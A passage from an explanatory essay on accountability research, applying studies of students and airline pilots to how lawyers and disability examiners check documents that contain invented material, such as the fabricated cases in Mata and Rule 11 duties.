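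The researchers told some students that they would be accountable for their overall performance, and others that they would be accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, their response speed, or their performance on a separate tracking task. Another group was not accountable for anything. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds, but accountability for speed or tracking had no such benefit.

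An office can therefore hold reviewers strictly accountable without making errors rarer. If a manager appraises an examiner on how many letters she approves each day, the examiner is accountable for speed. The threat of discipline will make her faster, but the letter with the invented lifting test will still go out.

The students were not professionals, and the computer was far simpler than a language model. An earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, published in 1998, was less encouraging. Telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to report it. Professionals, perhaps including lawyers, may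 also have less to gain from being told they are accountable, because they already know that their job depends on the outcome.

In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Before making a decision, people need to know that they will have to explain it. Their audience should be well informed and care about both accuracy and how they reached the decision, and they should not know what it wants to hear. Otherwise they tend to say what they think the audience wants, or to defend a choice they have already made. The *Mata* lawyers are a good example of the second, because they stood by their invented cases when a judge questioned them.

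Rule 11 meets several of these conditions. A lawyer knows about the duty before he files, and the judge is well informed and considers whether the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry. The main difference from the experiment is that the students expected to answer for their performance, while most lawyers who skip that inquiry will never have to answer for it. A mild but certain consequence might therefore prevent more errors than a severe but rare one, though nobody appears to have tested this with language models.

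A supervisor in a disability office could pick five of each examiner's decisions at random every week and ask her to show which pages of the file support them. The examiner would not know in advance which five. At ten minutes each, the check would take the two of them less than an hour a week. But the office would first have to give the examiner enough time to read the files.
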